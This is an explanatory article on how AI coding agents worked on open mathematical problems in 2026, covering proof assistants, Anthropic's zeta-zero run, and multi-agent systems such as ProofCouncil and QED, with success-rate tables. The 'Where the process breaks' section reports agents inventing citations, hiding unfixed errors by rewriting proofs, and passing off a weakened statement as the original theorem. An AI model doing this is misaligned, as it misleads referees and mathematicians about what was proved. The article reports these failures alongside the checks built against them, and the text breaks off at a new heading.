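# AI coding agents in mathematical research: how proofs are found and checked, and who gets the credit

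## What are coding agents, proofs and proof assistants?

An AI coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It runs commands, writes and executes programs, reads files and papers, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Companies built these agents for software engineers, but since 2025 mathematicians and AI companies have also used them on unsolved problems in mathematics. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the prime numbers that dates from 1859. Many of the new proofs are written as computer code that a machine can check line by line. Some run to millions of lines, and no person has read them. Mathematicians' older customs for deciding whether a proof is right and who deserves credit for it assume a human author and a human reader.

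### Problems, proofs and counterexamples

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question with no known proof or disproof. A simple example is whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do, or 101 and 103. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. By September 2026 mathematicians had proved the weaker result that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra helped to establish that bound, according to the *About* page of Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops the proof-checking software Lean.

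A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe but have not proved. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Computers have listed huge numbers of these pairs, which is decent evidence for the conjecture but doesn't prove it, because any such list is finite.

A proof is a chain of reasoning that rules out every exception. For example, Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. If you multiply together all the primes in any finite list and add 1, you get a number that has a prime factor. That factor can't be on the list, because dividing the number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so no finite list contains every prime.

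A counterexample is a single case that shows a general statement is false. For example, n = 40 is a counterexample to the conjecture that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The formula gives primes for every n from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43 and 47, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

Checking a counterexample can be far easier than finding it. In July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map built from polynomials can be run backwards. The counterexample is a map that fits on three lines. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), called the check "extremely quick" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog *What's new*. He also thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the map. A long proof is harder to check because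 a person or a program has to go through all of it.

### How a result gains acceptance, and who gets the credit

A mathematician with a new proof usually posts it as a preprint, a paper that anyone can download before a journal has examined it, and submits it to a journal. The editor sends it to referees, experts in the area who report errors and gaps. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes the referee as "someone with no stake in the proof being true", which matters because authors tend to believe their own proofs.

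Refereeing can take months or years, but experts often decide sooner whether a proof is correct. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which arrangement packs equal spheres most densely in eight-dimensional space. "You just start reading the paper and you know this is correct," Peter Sarnak of Princeton told Quanta Magazine (2016). Within a week Viazovska and four colleagues had extended the method to 24 dimensions.

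Experts can also miss errors when they check a proof. In 2004 one mathematician spent about a hundred hours checking every detail of a colleague's proof of the Jacobian conjecture in two dimensions, and announced that it was correct. At least five wrong proofs had been published by then. The two-dimensional case is still open.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, states that a proof should give both certainty and an understanding of why its conclusion holds. It adds that following an argument should in principle require no proprietary knowledge or equipment. Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, divides research into six stages: proposing a conjecture, solving it, verifying the solution, understanding why it works, communicating it, and applying it elsewhere.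 The AI systems Liu describes work on solving and verifying.

Credit in mathematics goes to whoever is recognized as the first to obtain a result, which is called having priority. The date on a preprint often settles who was first. The people named as authors take credit for the paper and are responsible for any mistakes. Its citations record whose theorems and ideas it builds on. Hiring and funding committees rely on all of this, so publishing a result a week after someone else can seriously harm a young researcher's career.

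AI makes credit hard to assign even in a friendly collaboration. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, and two colleagues worked with DeepMind researchers and systems built on Google's Gemini model to prove a statement in algebraic geometry. They began with a simple case, for which the systems returned an elegant proof. Its structure showed them how the general argument should go, so they sketched that argument and had the model fill in the details. "Who is that idea due to?" Vakil asked in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. "Is it due to us? Is it due to the model?"

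### From chatbot to coding agent

A large language model continues text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, so "unbelievable" might split into "un", "believ" and "able". Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Liu describes the model mathematically as a function from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary, with parameters that training adjusts to improve its predictions.

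Companies charge by the token, so the number of output tokens, the ones the model writes, is a rough measure of how much work went into an answer. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives a cost of roughly $2,000 for the tokens behind its ten solutions, at the price of the company's Sol model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read that figure as the cost of each solution, and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it spent similar sums on without solving them.

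A chatbot answers and then waits, so the person still has a lot to do. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, asked ChatGPT a question from 1983 about whether a well-known optimization method due to Yurii Nesterov always settles at the minimum or can overshoot and oscillate forever. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs, but each contained correct steps that looked useful. Ryu checked every answer, kept the sound parts and fed them back with a new prompt. "I had to play the role of the verifier," Ryu told Quanta Magazine. After about 12 hours of this over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version. The full proof took a few more days.

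A coding agent automates much of what Ryu did by hand. Liu defines an agent in the usual way, as a model plus a harness, which is all the software around the model. The model can write a request in a set format, for instance to run a program. The harness then carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model continues from.

Suppose someone asks an agent whether n² + n + 41 is always prime. The model writes a short program that tries n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The harness runs the program and adds its output to the context, showing that the formula fails at n = 40. The model then writes up the counterexample. The loop runs only once or twice here, but it can run for days on a research problem.

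A search of that length runs into the limit on how many tokens a context can hold, so agents keep their memory in files. An agent might store the lemmas it has proved (small theorems used to prove a larger one) and the approaches that failed, and look them up when it needs them. The two best-known coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, run on the user's own computer and keep these files there. Both companies also sell their models as chatbots, some of which can search the web and run code too, so there is no clear distinction between chatbots and agents.

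Besides the problem of size, a long context can mix several lines of work, and Liu writes that even a strong model then loses track of which one it is pursuing. One remedy is the subagent, an agent that another agent starts and briefs for one part of a task. Each subagent can have its own context, so one can test small cases while another tries to prove a lemma, and their work stays separate. A multi-agent system goes further, with many agents working on one task at once, dividing the work and exchanging messages.

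AI systems have also produced important mathematics with less supporting software. In May 2026 a model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) attributes the proof to a general-purpose reasoning model that had no scaffolding to steer it through proof strategies.

### Why programming tools suit mathematics

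In *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, Kearns and Roth (2026) compare the languages mathematicians use to write proofs with programming languages such as Python, and find that AI has become proficient in both. Using agentic tools, they wrote a mathematical paper in three weeks that would normally have taken them months. Their comparison plausibly explains why a tool for programmers would help mathematicians, but there are also more practical reasons.

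Mathematicians experiment by working out small cases and looking for a pattern, and a program can get through many more cases than a person can. In October 2025 five mathematicians were studying a quantity attached to the ways of shuffling a deck of cards, and wanted to know how large it could get. A colleague at Google DeepMind ran the question overnight on AlphaEvolve, a system that writes Python programs and improves them by a kind of artificial evolution. AlphaEvolve produced about 50 lines of code, which shrank to about five when the number of cards was a power of 2. While working out what those five lines did, the mathematicians found high-dimensional cubes that they had not been looking for and that nobody had noticed in 50 years of work on the subject.

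Geordie Williamson, one of the five, told Quanta Magazine that most such experiments fail. But an experiment that would have taken two weeks now takes 20 minutes, so a failed one wastes little time.

Agents can also search the literature in the middle of a proof, when they need a lemma. Igor Pak of UCLA finds ChatGPT better than Google Scholar at locating references, because Scholar does not search by meaning. Rethlas, an open-source agent that Liu describes, uses a search engine over 8.51 million mathematical statements from journal papers and textbooks. When Epoch AI, an organisation that tests models, sets them open problems, it gives them an offline collection of mathematics papers and a computer algebra system, which is software for exact calculation with formulas.

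A coding agent normally writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. It can work on a proof in the same way if the proof is written as code, as it is in Lean.

### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is software in which a person or an AI writes a proof as code that a computer can check step by step. Most of the AI results of 2026 used Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, but *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) used another proof assistant, Isabelle. Lean users share a library, Mathlib, which by May 2025 held more than 210,000 theorems that new proofs can build on. Translating a statement or a proof into code that a proof assistant can check is called formalization. It requires far more detail than a journal does, because the software doesn't accept a step just because it would be obvious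 to an expert. Formalization also appeals to AI companies because, as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* explains, a computer can mark formal proofs without human help, so companies can generate and check vast numbers of problems and train their models on the results.

### Events of 2026

Viazovska's eight-dimensional sphere packing proof, which Sarnak could recognise as correct on reading, took almost two years to formalize in Lean. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that the project began in March 2024 and ended in February 2026, with an AI system called Gauss, from the company Math, Inc., completing the final stages. Gauss helped to finish the project in five days, according to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*. The human team had mixed feelings.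 Sidharth Hariharan told Scientific American that they had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the work.

Expectations had shifted by December, when OpenAI had just released two proofs that exotic four-dimensional spheres exist. These are spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that Lean had accepted the central theorem, but that check covers only one of the two proofs. The other follows a programme that Kim Morrison, who runs a blog about Lean, helped to develop as a research mathematician. Morrison (2026) joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that this proof had no Lean version yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" So much happened between February and December that Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*,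 a column on mathematics and AI, comes out weekly.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February | Gauss and a human team complete the Lean formalization of sphere packing in eight dimensions | Hariharan and colleagues |
| February | First Proof: AI systems solve over half of ten research questions that mathematicians set as a test | Quanta Magazine |
| 20 May | OpenAI announces that a model has disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture | OpenAI |
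| 2 June | A working group publishes the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics | *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* |
| 20 July | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announces a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable | Ramos and colleagues |
| 1 August | OpenAI releases results on ten open problems, each with a Lean proof | Liu |
| September | OpenAI releases a Lean proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach unbounded speed in finite time if an outside force acts on it | Liu |
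| 6 October | OpenAI publishes a repository of 722 AI-generated manuscripts | Quanta Magazine (date), Liu (count) |
| 20 November | Alpöge releases a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude | Liu |
| 20 November | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge post a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force | Liu |
| 4 December | OpenAI dates six papers on exotic four-dimensional spheres, which disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | GeekRadar |

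## How does an agent work on an open problem?

Agents work on an open problem much as a research group would. They fix the exact question, read the literature, try several approaches, test them on a computer, draft a proof and look for errors in it. When they find an error, they repair the proof or start again. Anthropic published transcripts of one such search, from August 2026, so readers can follow the steps in detail.

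### The August 2026 run

The search concerned the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros (the points where it equals 0) determine how the primes are distributed. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis states that all of them lie on the strip's centre line, called the critical line. Nobody had proved or disproved the hypothesis when the search began, and one measure of progress was the share of these zeros that mathematicians could prove to be on the line. Atle Selberg showed in 1942 that the share is above zero, and Norman Levinson raised the proven share to a third in 1974. By 2020 the record was just over 5/12, according to *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026), the paper on the new result, which names the AI model Claude as its author.

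Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. In a first session in Claude Code, the model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In a second session, it started about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 shell commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens in total. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

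### Dividing the work

The coordinator, the agent that talked to Sumner in the second session, mainly wrote briefs for subagents, according to Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, an account that Claude compiled from the logs and that no human edited. The coordinator did almost no mathematics itself. Each brief named a target, listed earlier reports to read and usually included a forecast of the outcome. The subagent saw nothing else, so it could not read the conversation with Sumner or the other subagents' messages. When it finished, it returned a short report and left its notes and code on disk.

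Most briefs also required a control, a function that closely resembles the zeta function but for which the equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis is false. If an argument "proves" the hypothesis for this function too, it must contain a mistake. This is a quick way to discard a bad idea before anyone spends hours on the details.

The first session had left a file of 106 ideas that had passed that session's tests. The coordinator found only known theorems, restatements of the hypothesis, finite numerical checks and near-tautologies among them, and then used the file as a list of ideas not to repeat. It opened 13 new lines of attack within half an hour, and all those that ran failed. Of the 60 subagents it launched in the session, 30 made unsuccessful attempts on the hypothesis, 13 refereed or rechecked other subagents' work, and two supplied the core ideas of the final proof.

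### An empty route, turned around

The first of those two, a subagent labelled E2, was assigned to work on zeros off the critical line. Any such zeros come in pairs, mirrored across the line. One can calculate a certain matrix, a square table of numbers, from either the primes or the zeros. Its eigenvalues are a list of numbers that sums up how the matrix acts, and each off-line pair can contribute one negative eigenvalue. The coordinator's plan was to try to show from the primes that there are few negative eigenvalues, and to conclude that there are few zeros off the line.

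Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is an annotated transcript of E2's three and a half hours of work. E2 spent seven minutes reading the files of three earlier subagents, and then the log has no entries for 32 minutes. About 50 minutes in, before running any computation of its own, E2 wrote that the number of negative eigenvalues was "IDENTICALLY ZERO in every computable range" and that there was "nothing to fit". In any range where people have already checked that the zeros are on the line, there are no off-line pairs to produce a negative eigenvalue. A low count also doesn't rule out off-line zeros, because a matrix of limited size can miss them.

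E2 then checked this numerically. Its first test gave 33 negative eigenvalues when it calculated the matrix from the primes, but none when it used the zeros. E2 counted again without an intermediate rescaling step that had magnified small numerical errors, and found none. It then tested a range containing 639 zeros, using primes up to a million, and again found no negative eigenvalues.

After two more long silences, E2 added a section to its notes that counted the positive eigenvalues instead. The argument is short. Take all the zeros in some range of heights and write

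- N for the number of zeros,
- s for the number of distinct zeros on the line,
- p for the number of off-line pairs,
- n for the number of positive eigenvalues.

Each zero on the line and each off-line pair gives at most one positive eigenvalue, so n ≤ s + p. Each pair consists of two zeros, so N ≥ s + 2p. Doubling the first inequality and subtracting the second gives s ≥ 2n − N. Every positive eigenvalue beyond N/2 therefore guarantees a zero on the line.

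It remains to show that n is large, and the primes are enough for that. In suitable units, and ignoring errors that become negligible high up the line, the eigenvalues add up to N and their squares add up to 4N/3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that n is at least N² ÷ (4N/3) = 3N/4. So s is at least 2 × 3N/4 − N = N/2, which means that at least half the zeros are on the line.

Part of the credit belongs to the brief, which included the question of whether the route could reproduce a result like Selberg's. E2 therefore had an example of what a valuable theorem would look like. But the brief contained nothing about counting positive eigenvalues, and it is unclear how E2 arrived at that idea because the published log omits the model's private reasoning. The one early trace is a column E2 added to a script, 77 minutes before the new argument appears, to estimate what fraction of the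 eigenvalues must be positive.

### Referees that add to the proof

E2 ended with a ranked list of ways it could be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new". The coordinator told Sumner "my prior is that it's wrong", and within ten minutes it had launched three referees, each with one weak point to attack and no access to the others' reports. The first tried to show that zeros outside the chosen range could contribute positive eigenvalues, the second looked for a hidden use of the Riemann hypothesis in the calculation with primes, and the third checked the linear algebra.

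None of the referees refuted the argument, but their findings did change it. The first found a gap, a false assumption about an auxiliary matrix, and suggested doing without that matrix. A fourth referee worked out the details. The third noticed that a small variation of the argument also shows that at least half the zeros are simple, meaning that the function crosses zero there without flattening out. Another subagent proved the calculation with primes again without access to E2's version.

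Much of the reading also came at this stage, since E2 had worked without internet access and cited everything from memory. The referees found that its calculation with primes matched a theorem that Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh had already published. The match was evidence that the calculation was correct, but it also meant that less of the proof was new than E2's notes suggested.

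Sumner then wrote "Push it to 2/3". The coordinator briefed one subagent to improve the choice of matrix, which raised the bound only from 0.5 to 0.5066. It briefed another, E2-pairs, to reduce the loss from off-line pairs in the count. E2-pairs ran experiments that contradicted a premise of its brief, found a different inequality and saved a five-line proof to disk. Four minutes later an infrastructure error stopped it mid-sentence. Because the proof was saved, the coordinator could read it, check it and restart the subagent within minutes.

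The new inequality splits the matrix into P, the contribution of zeros on the line, and Q, the contribution of off-line pairs:

s ≥ 2 tr P + 4 tr Q − 4p − ‖P + Q‖²

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues, and ‖P + Q‖² is the sum of the squares of the whole matrix's eigenvalues, which is 4N/3 as before. The first two terms equal 4N − 2 tr P because tr P + tr Q = N. Also, 2 tr P + 4p is at most 2N, because tr P is at most the number of zeros on the line and each pair accounts for two more zeros. Therefore s ≥ 4N − 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3. A better choice of matrix raises the fraction from 2/3 to 0.6725, which is the 67.2% in Anthropic's announcement.

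One of the two referees for this step gave the inequality at least a 99% chance of being right, but gave the whole theorem only about 40% because it had not examined the calculation with primes. The theorem is true, so the second estimate was too pessimistic, but caution was reasonable because only copies of one model had checked the result at that point. After reviewing the final draft, the coordinator recommended that a person read it next.

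Two mathematicians at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the proof, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, read the paper. Claude also produced a Lean version with another staff member, Eric Easley. After the draft had gone out, further copies of the model refereeing it found that E2-pairs' inequality implies that two thirds of the zeros are simple and lie on the line, where the draft had claimed only half.

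### What the human supplied

Sumner chose the problem, supplied the machine and access to the model, and kept the search going when the coordinator was ready to report failure. He also suggested three mathematical approaches, none of which contributed to the result. He did not choose the approach that worked, supply any step of the proof or check the mathematics.

Anthropic describes Sumner's messages as mostly encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", but at least two also steered the work. E2 exists because he asked for "more ideas and directions" after about 21 hours of almost entirely negative results, and the second half of the proof began with his request for two thirds. In its longer account, Anthropic calls his part "thin in content and decisive in direction". But three minutes before the request for two thirds, the coordinator had guessed that he would make it,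 so a program that told the coordinator to pursue its own next step might have done as well.

It is unclear whether the encouragement helped, because nobody ran the same search without it. Anthropic thinks it overcame some of the model's initial skepticism. The coordinator replied that a proof either survives refereeing or doesn't, and that "confidence is not an input to that". Claude offers the paper's advice on prompting as "a sample of one".

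### A search with an expert in it

Google DeepMind built its AI co-mathematician for users who know the subject. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the user first agrees on the exact question with a coordinator agent. In the paper's example, a user wants upper bounds for a variant of the moving sofa problem, which asks how large a shape can get round a corner in a corridor. The coordinator asks whether the user wants to prove that a known bound is the best possible or would accept any new bound. Work starts after the user approves a list of goals.

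Each goal then goes to one or more workstreams, which have their own coordinators and can start subagents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. A workstream can't mark its report as complete until every reviewer agent has approved it. If a workstream gets stuck, the user sees a warning and can suggest a way forward. The system also keeps failed attempts so later workstreams can learn from them.

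Marc Lackenby, one of the first users, tried it on problem 21.10 of the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. Mathematicians often describe a group by a presentation, which lists generators of the group and equations, called relations, that they satisfy. For example, one generator a and the single relation a⁶ = 1 describe a group with six elements, all powers of a. Without that relation, the powers of a never repeat and the group is infinite. The problem asks whether every finite group has a presentation in which deleting any one relation makes the group infinite.

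Lackenby typed in the problem, and the system started two workstreams, one looking for a proof and the other for a disproof. The first draft Lackenby received was a proof, with a warning that a reviewer agent had found a flaw in it. Lackenby read it anyway and saw a "really, really clever proof strategy". When he got to the reviewer's objection, he realised he knew how to fill the gap. He explained the correction, and the system wrote up a complete proof that the answer is yes. Lackenby then generalised the result, added examples and uploaded the paper for a last review, which found two minor issues.

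The workstream behind the strategy began by searching for presentations that *lack* the property, and found two. It then developed a general method for making more, but these didn't refute the statement, because a group with a presentation that lacks the property may also have one that has it. When the workstream sent a report on this for review, a reviewer agent spotted a way to prove the original statement. The idea for the proof therefore came from a reviewer, as did the objection from which Lackenby learned what was missing.

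An automatic system would probably have discarded that draft or kept patching it. Lackenby could use it because he knew the area, and he thinks the system works best for people who do. But his case is favourable. Zheng and colleagues selected their examples, and they report that some other users found the system less effective.

### Two open systems

Other groups have built systems that run without an expert and have published the code. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) uses an author agent and a critic agent, both built on GPT-5.5 Pro. The author agent maintains the proof, a bibliography and a file of research notes that records partial results and dead ends. It can consult a "council" of three models from different companies or have a coding agent run a computation. The critic keeps its memory of earlier rounds so it can follow the author agent's progress, but the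 system replaces it with a fresh critic every three rounds. A proof counts as finished only if a fresh critic accepts it.

An, Ye and colleagues (2026) designed *QED*, a multi-agent system, to address seven ways in which coding agents failed at research-level proofs. Two of these failures show the approach. Agents tended to write "clearly" at the hardest point of a proof and explain the easy steps at length, so QED makes the prover label the key original steps, and the verifier checks whether those steps are proved. Agents also gave up on a plan as soon as it became difficult, so for hard problems QED has one agent write the plan and another carry it out. After a failure, a third agent, the regulator, decides whether to repair the proof, revise the plan or start over. A typical configuration allows three proof attempts per version of a plan, two revisions of each plan and three plans in all.

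| System | Who sets the direction | How it criticises attempts | What memory it keeps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code zeta run | Sumner sets broad targets; the coordinator picks the routes | Separate referees attack assigned weak points; other subagents re-prove key steps | Reports, notes, code and a list of failed ideas | Anthropic |
| AI co-mathematician | The user approves goals and can intervene at any time | Every reviewer agent must approve a report | Shared files, earlier versions and failed workstreams | Zheng and colleagues |
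| ProofCouncil | A person supplies the problem; the author agent does the rest | A critic with a memory, then a fresh critic | Proof, bibliography and research notes | Schmitt and colleagues |
| QED | A person supplies the problem; on hard problems a planning agent sets the route | One verifier checks the statement, citations and structure; another checks each step | Earlier proofs and plans, with the reasons they failed | An and colleagues |

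### Where the process breaks

A critic that reviews the same proof for a long time can start to miss its errors. On one of the ten problems in the second round of First Proof, a test on unpublished research questions, ProofCouncil's long-running critic accepted the draft seven times, and fresh critics rejected it each time. The human referees also judged the solution incomplete. Zheng and colleagues describe a related problem in which an author agent that can't repair an error may keep rewriting the proof until the reviewer can no longer see the error. They say this is rare, but such arguments can be hard for people to untangle too. In other cases, the author and reviewer never agree and the reasoning gets worse with each round, a pattern known as a "death spiral".

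Fresh critics make mistakes as well. On another First Proof problem, one accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim that none of the cited references proved. When Schmitt and colleagues later gave the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro again, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It identified the gap as serious after it was given a human solution, which an open problem does not have. On a third problem, the critic rejected in every round a proof that the human referees considered correct apart from minor revisions.

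Bad lemmas often get into a proof through false citations. An and colleagues found that without a dedicated check, a high percentage of the citations in research-level proofs by strong models were faulty. For example, some cited an invented theorem or a real source that didn't contain the claim. QED therefore compares each cited statement with its source.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model can referee its own work. In An and colleagues' early experiments, a model judged its own proofs too leniently, even when it checked them in a separate session. In their later tests, GPT-5.5 served as both prover and verifier. It accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17 acceptances. Separate contexts and narrow, explicit checks may explain the improvement. But 17 is a small sample. Even if one in six accepted proofs were wrong, there would be about a 5% chance of getting 17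 correct ones in a row.

A correct proof can also answer the wrong question. An and colleagues saw models change a quantifier, add an assumption or prove a special case, and present the result as the original theorem. QED has a verifier compare the two statements word by word, which catches altered wording but not cases where the proof's author misunderstands the original. Two of the 21 ProofCouncil solutions that researchers reviewed were correct proofs of easier problems. The critic had interpreted the question the same way as the author, and only an expert who knew the intended meaning noticed the mistake.

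Changing the question is sometimes acceptable. Sumner asked for the Riemann hypothesis to be settled and got a theorem about two thirds of the zeros instead. When he asked whether the paper proved or disproved the hypothesis, the coordinator said it did neither.

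## How often do agents solve open problems, and which kinds?

Agents fail at most of the open problems they try. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months of 2026. Calculating a success rate also requires the number of problems they attempted, which companies rarely publish. Terence Tao told the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that "successes are announced and failures are not," according to Adamczewski and Bloom in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

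A few studies report agents' failures as well as their successes. Success rates in these studies range from under 1% to 90%, and much of that variation comes from the choice of problems.

### Problems with an unpublished solution

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that someone has solved without publishing the solution, so the systems can't look up the answers. The organisers know that each problem has a fairly short proof.

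For the February 2026 round of *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could enter. The rules barred human mathematical input, but the organisers didn't enforce them or grade the entries. OpenAI's internal model solved about five, and Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia had six solutions accepted by a majority of assessors, according to Liu. For some problems, a person chose the best of a few attempts by OpenAI's model (OpenAI, *First Proof submissions*), so its total isn't a clean success rate.

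The organisers ran the June round themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, collected problems with proofs of at most eight pages and tried them on several strong models for up to 30 minutes each. They dropped two candidates that were close to published results. They kept ten problems that none of the models had solved, so the set was harder than a random sample of such problems. Four systems then had 24 hours each, with no human help, and 30 experts graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that needed no more than minor revisions. ProofCouncil did best, with six such solutions by its developers' count, though First Proof's later figures imply seven.

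The latest round took place in October 2026 and allowed proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil answered nine of the ten problems correctly and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI entered without an elaborate harness, answered seven. MerLean, an academic harness that runs on GPT-6 Astra and a second OpenAI model, answered four, so adding software to a model doesn't guarantee a better result. Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, answered none. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, submitted only five answers and got three right. This round deducted marks for wrong answers, so a system could avoid a penalty by withholding a doubtful proof.

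The cost of running ProofCouncil on all ten problems in a round fell from about $3,200 in June to $1,888 in October, and the cost for OpenAI's model alone fell from $117 to $36. Scores also rose, but the problems and the marking scheme had changed, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two rounds into a single success rate.

Mathematicians had already proved all the theorems in First Proof, but in June, AI systems found proofs that differed from the human ones on three problems. One of these proofs, for a problem about an equation with random influences, impressed the referees. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar question. On one problem, in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

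### Problems with no known solution

The ProofCouncil team also asked mathematicians, mainly at ETH Zurich, for open problems that they would like an AI to attempt. They received 30, and the people who sent them judged the answers. Schmitt and colleagues had 21 reviews back when they published:

- 5 solutions were complete,
- 2 were promising but not yet verified,
- 8 contained useful partial progress,
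- 4 had no apparent errors but made little progress,
- 2 solved an easier problem than the one intended.

The system solved 24% of the reviewed problems, or at least 17% of all 30. One of the problems came from a member of the team, who asked three outside experts to assess the solution. They judged the result new and the argument probably correct. The runs cost about $213 per problem. They also served as development tests, and technical errors disrupted three of them.

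QED's success rate was similar. Seven experts proposed 18 research projects for which they knew of no solution, and the system completed five, or 28%. The experts confirmed that all five results were original and nontrivial. According to An and colleagues, three were comparable to work in established specialist journals, and many of the failures were on longstanding problems.

Agents succeed much less often on famous lists of problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a database of them. In a February 2026 study of 700 of these problems, Aletheia solved four open ones on its own (0.6%).

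For a harder test, Bloom picked 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem and required each solution to be written in Lean. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems, and the other four scored zero. Lean makes the grading reliable but the task harder, because a system that finds the right argument but can't formalize it within the budget gets no credit.

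Epoch AI, which built this test with Bloom, also maintains FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of 14 research problems. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 became the first model to solve one of them. The problem, which ranked as only "moderately interesting", is about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points).

The largest sample comes from OpenAI's October 2026 release. An internal model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for 42% of the results. Within days of the release, it withdrew three results and repaired 14 others.

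The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. That figure excludes failed attempts, which made up more than nine in ten. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro for each result it published.

| Test | Problems, and who chose them | Who judged the answers | Correct | New | Source |
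|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, February 2026 | 10, from the organisers' research | Outside experts, informally | About 5 (OpenAI), 6 (Aletheia) | No new theorems | Liu |
| First Proof, June 2026 | 10, from contributing mathematicians | 30 expert referees | 6 or 7 (best system) | No new theorems; new arguments on 3 problems | Abouzaid and colleagues |
| First Proof, October 2026 | 10, from contributing mathematicians | 30 expert referees | 9 (best system) | No new theorems | First Proof |
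| ProofCouncil, mid-2026 | 30, from researchers | The same researchers, for 21 answers | 5, perhaps 7 | Researchers had considered the problems open | Schmitt and colleagues |
| QED, June 2026 | 18, from seven experts | The same experts | 5 | 5 | An and colleagues |
| Aletheia, February 2026 | 700, from the Erdős database | Human experts | 4 open problems | 4 | Liu |
| FrontierMath Erdős, 2026 | 68, from Bloom | Lean | 2 (best system) | Problems open in August 2026 | Adamczewski and Bloom |
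| OpenAI release, October 2026 | About 4,000, from OpenAI | Lean for 42%; OpenAI for the rest | About 234 in full | No separate count | Leech and colleagues |

The table suggests that agents do best on problems with short proofs and worst on problems that many people have already tried. It doesn't show a trend over time, because the systems, budgets and problems all differ.

By May 2025, Tao and three colleagues had tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, many of which ask for the best possible value of some quantity. Quanta Magazine reports that it slightly improved on the best known answer for 23 and matched it for 36. Such an improvement usually leaves the problem open, because a better answer may still exist.

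### What counts as solved

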